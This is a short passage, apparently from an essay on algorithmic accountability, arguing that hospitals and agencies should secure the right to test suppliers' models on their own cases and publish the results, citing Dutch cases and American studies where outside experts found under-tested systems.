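In both Dutch cases and in the American studies by Obermeyer's team and at Michigan, skilled people tested a system that its owner had not tested well enough. A hospital or agency that can negotiate only one term with a supplier should therefore ask for the right to test the model on its own cases and publish the results. A model card would help it decide what to test first.
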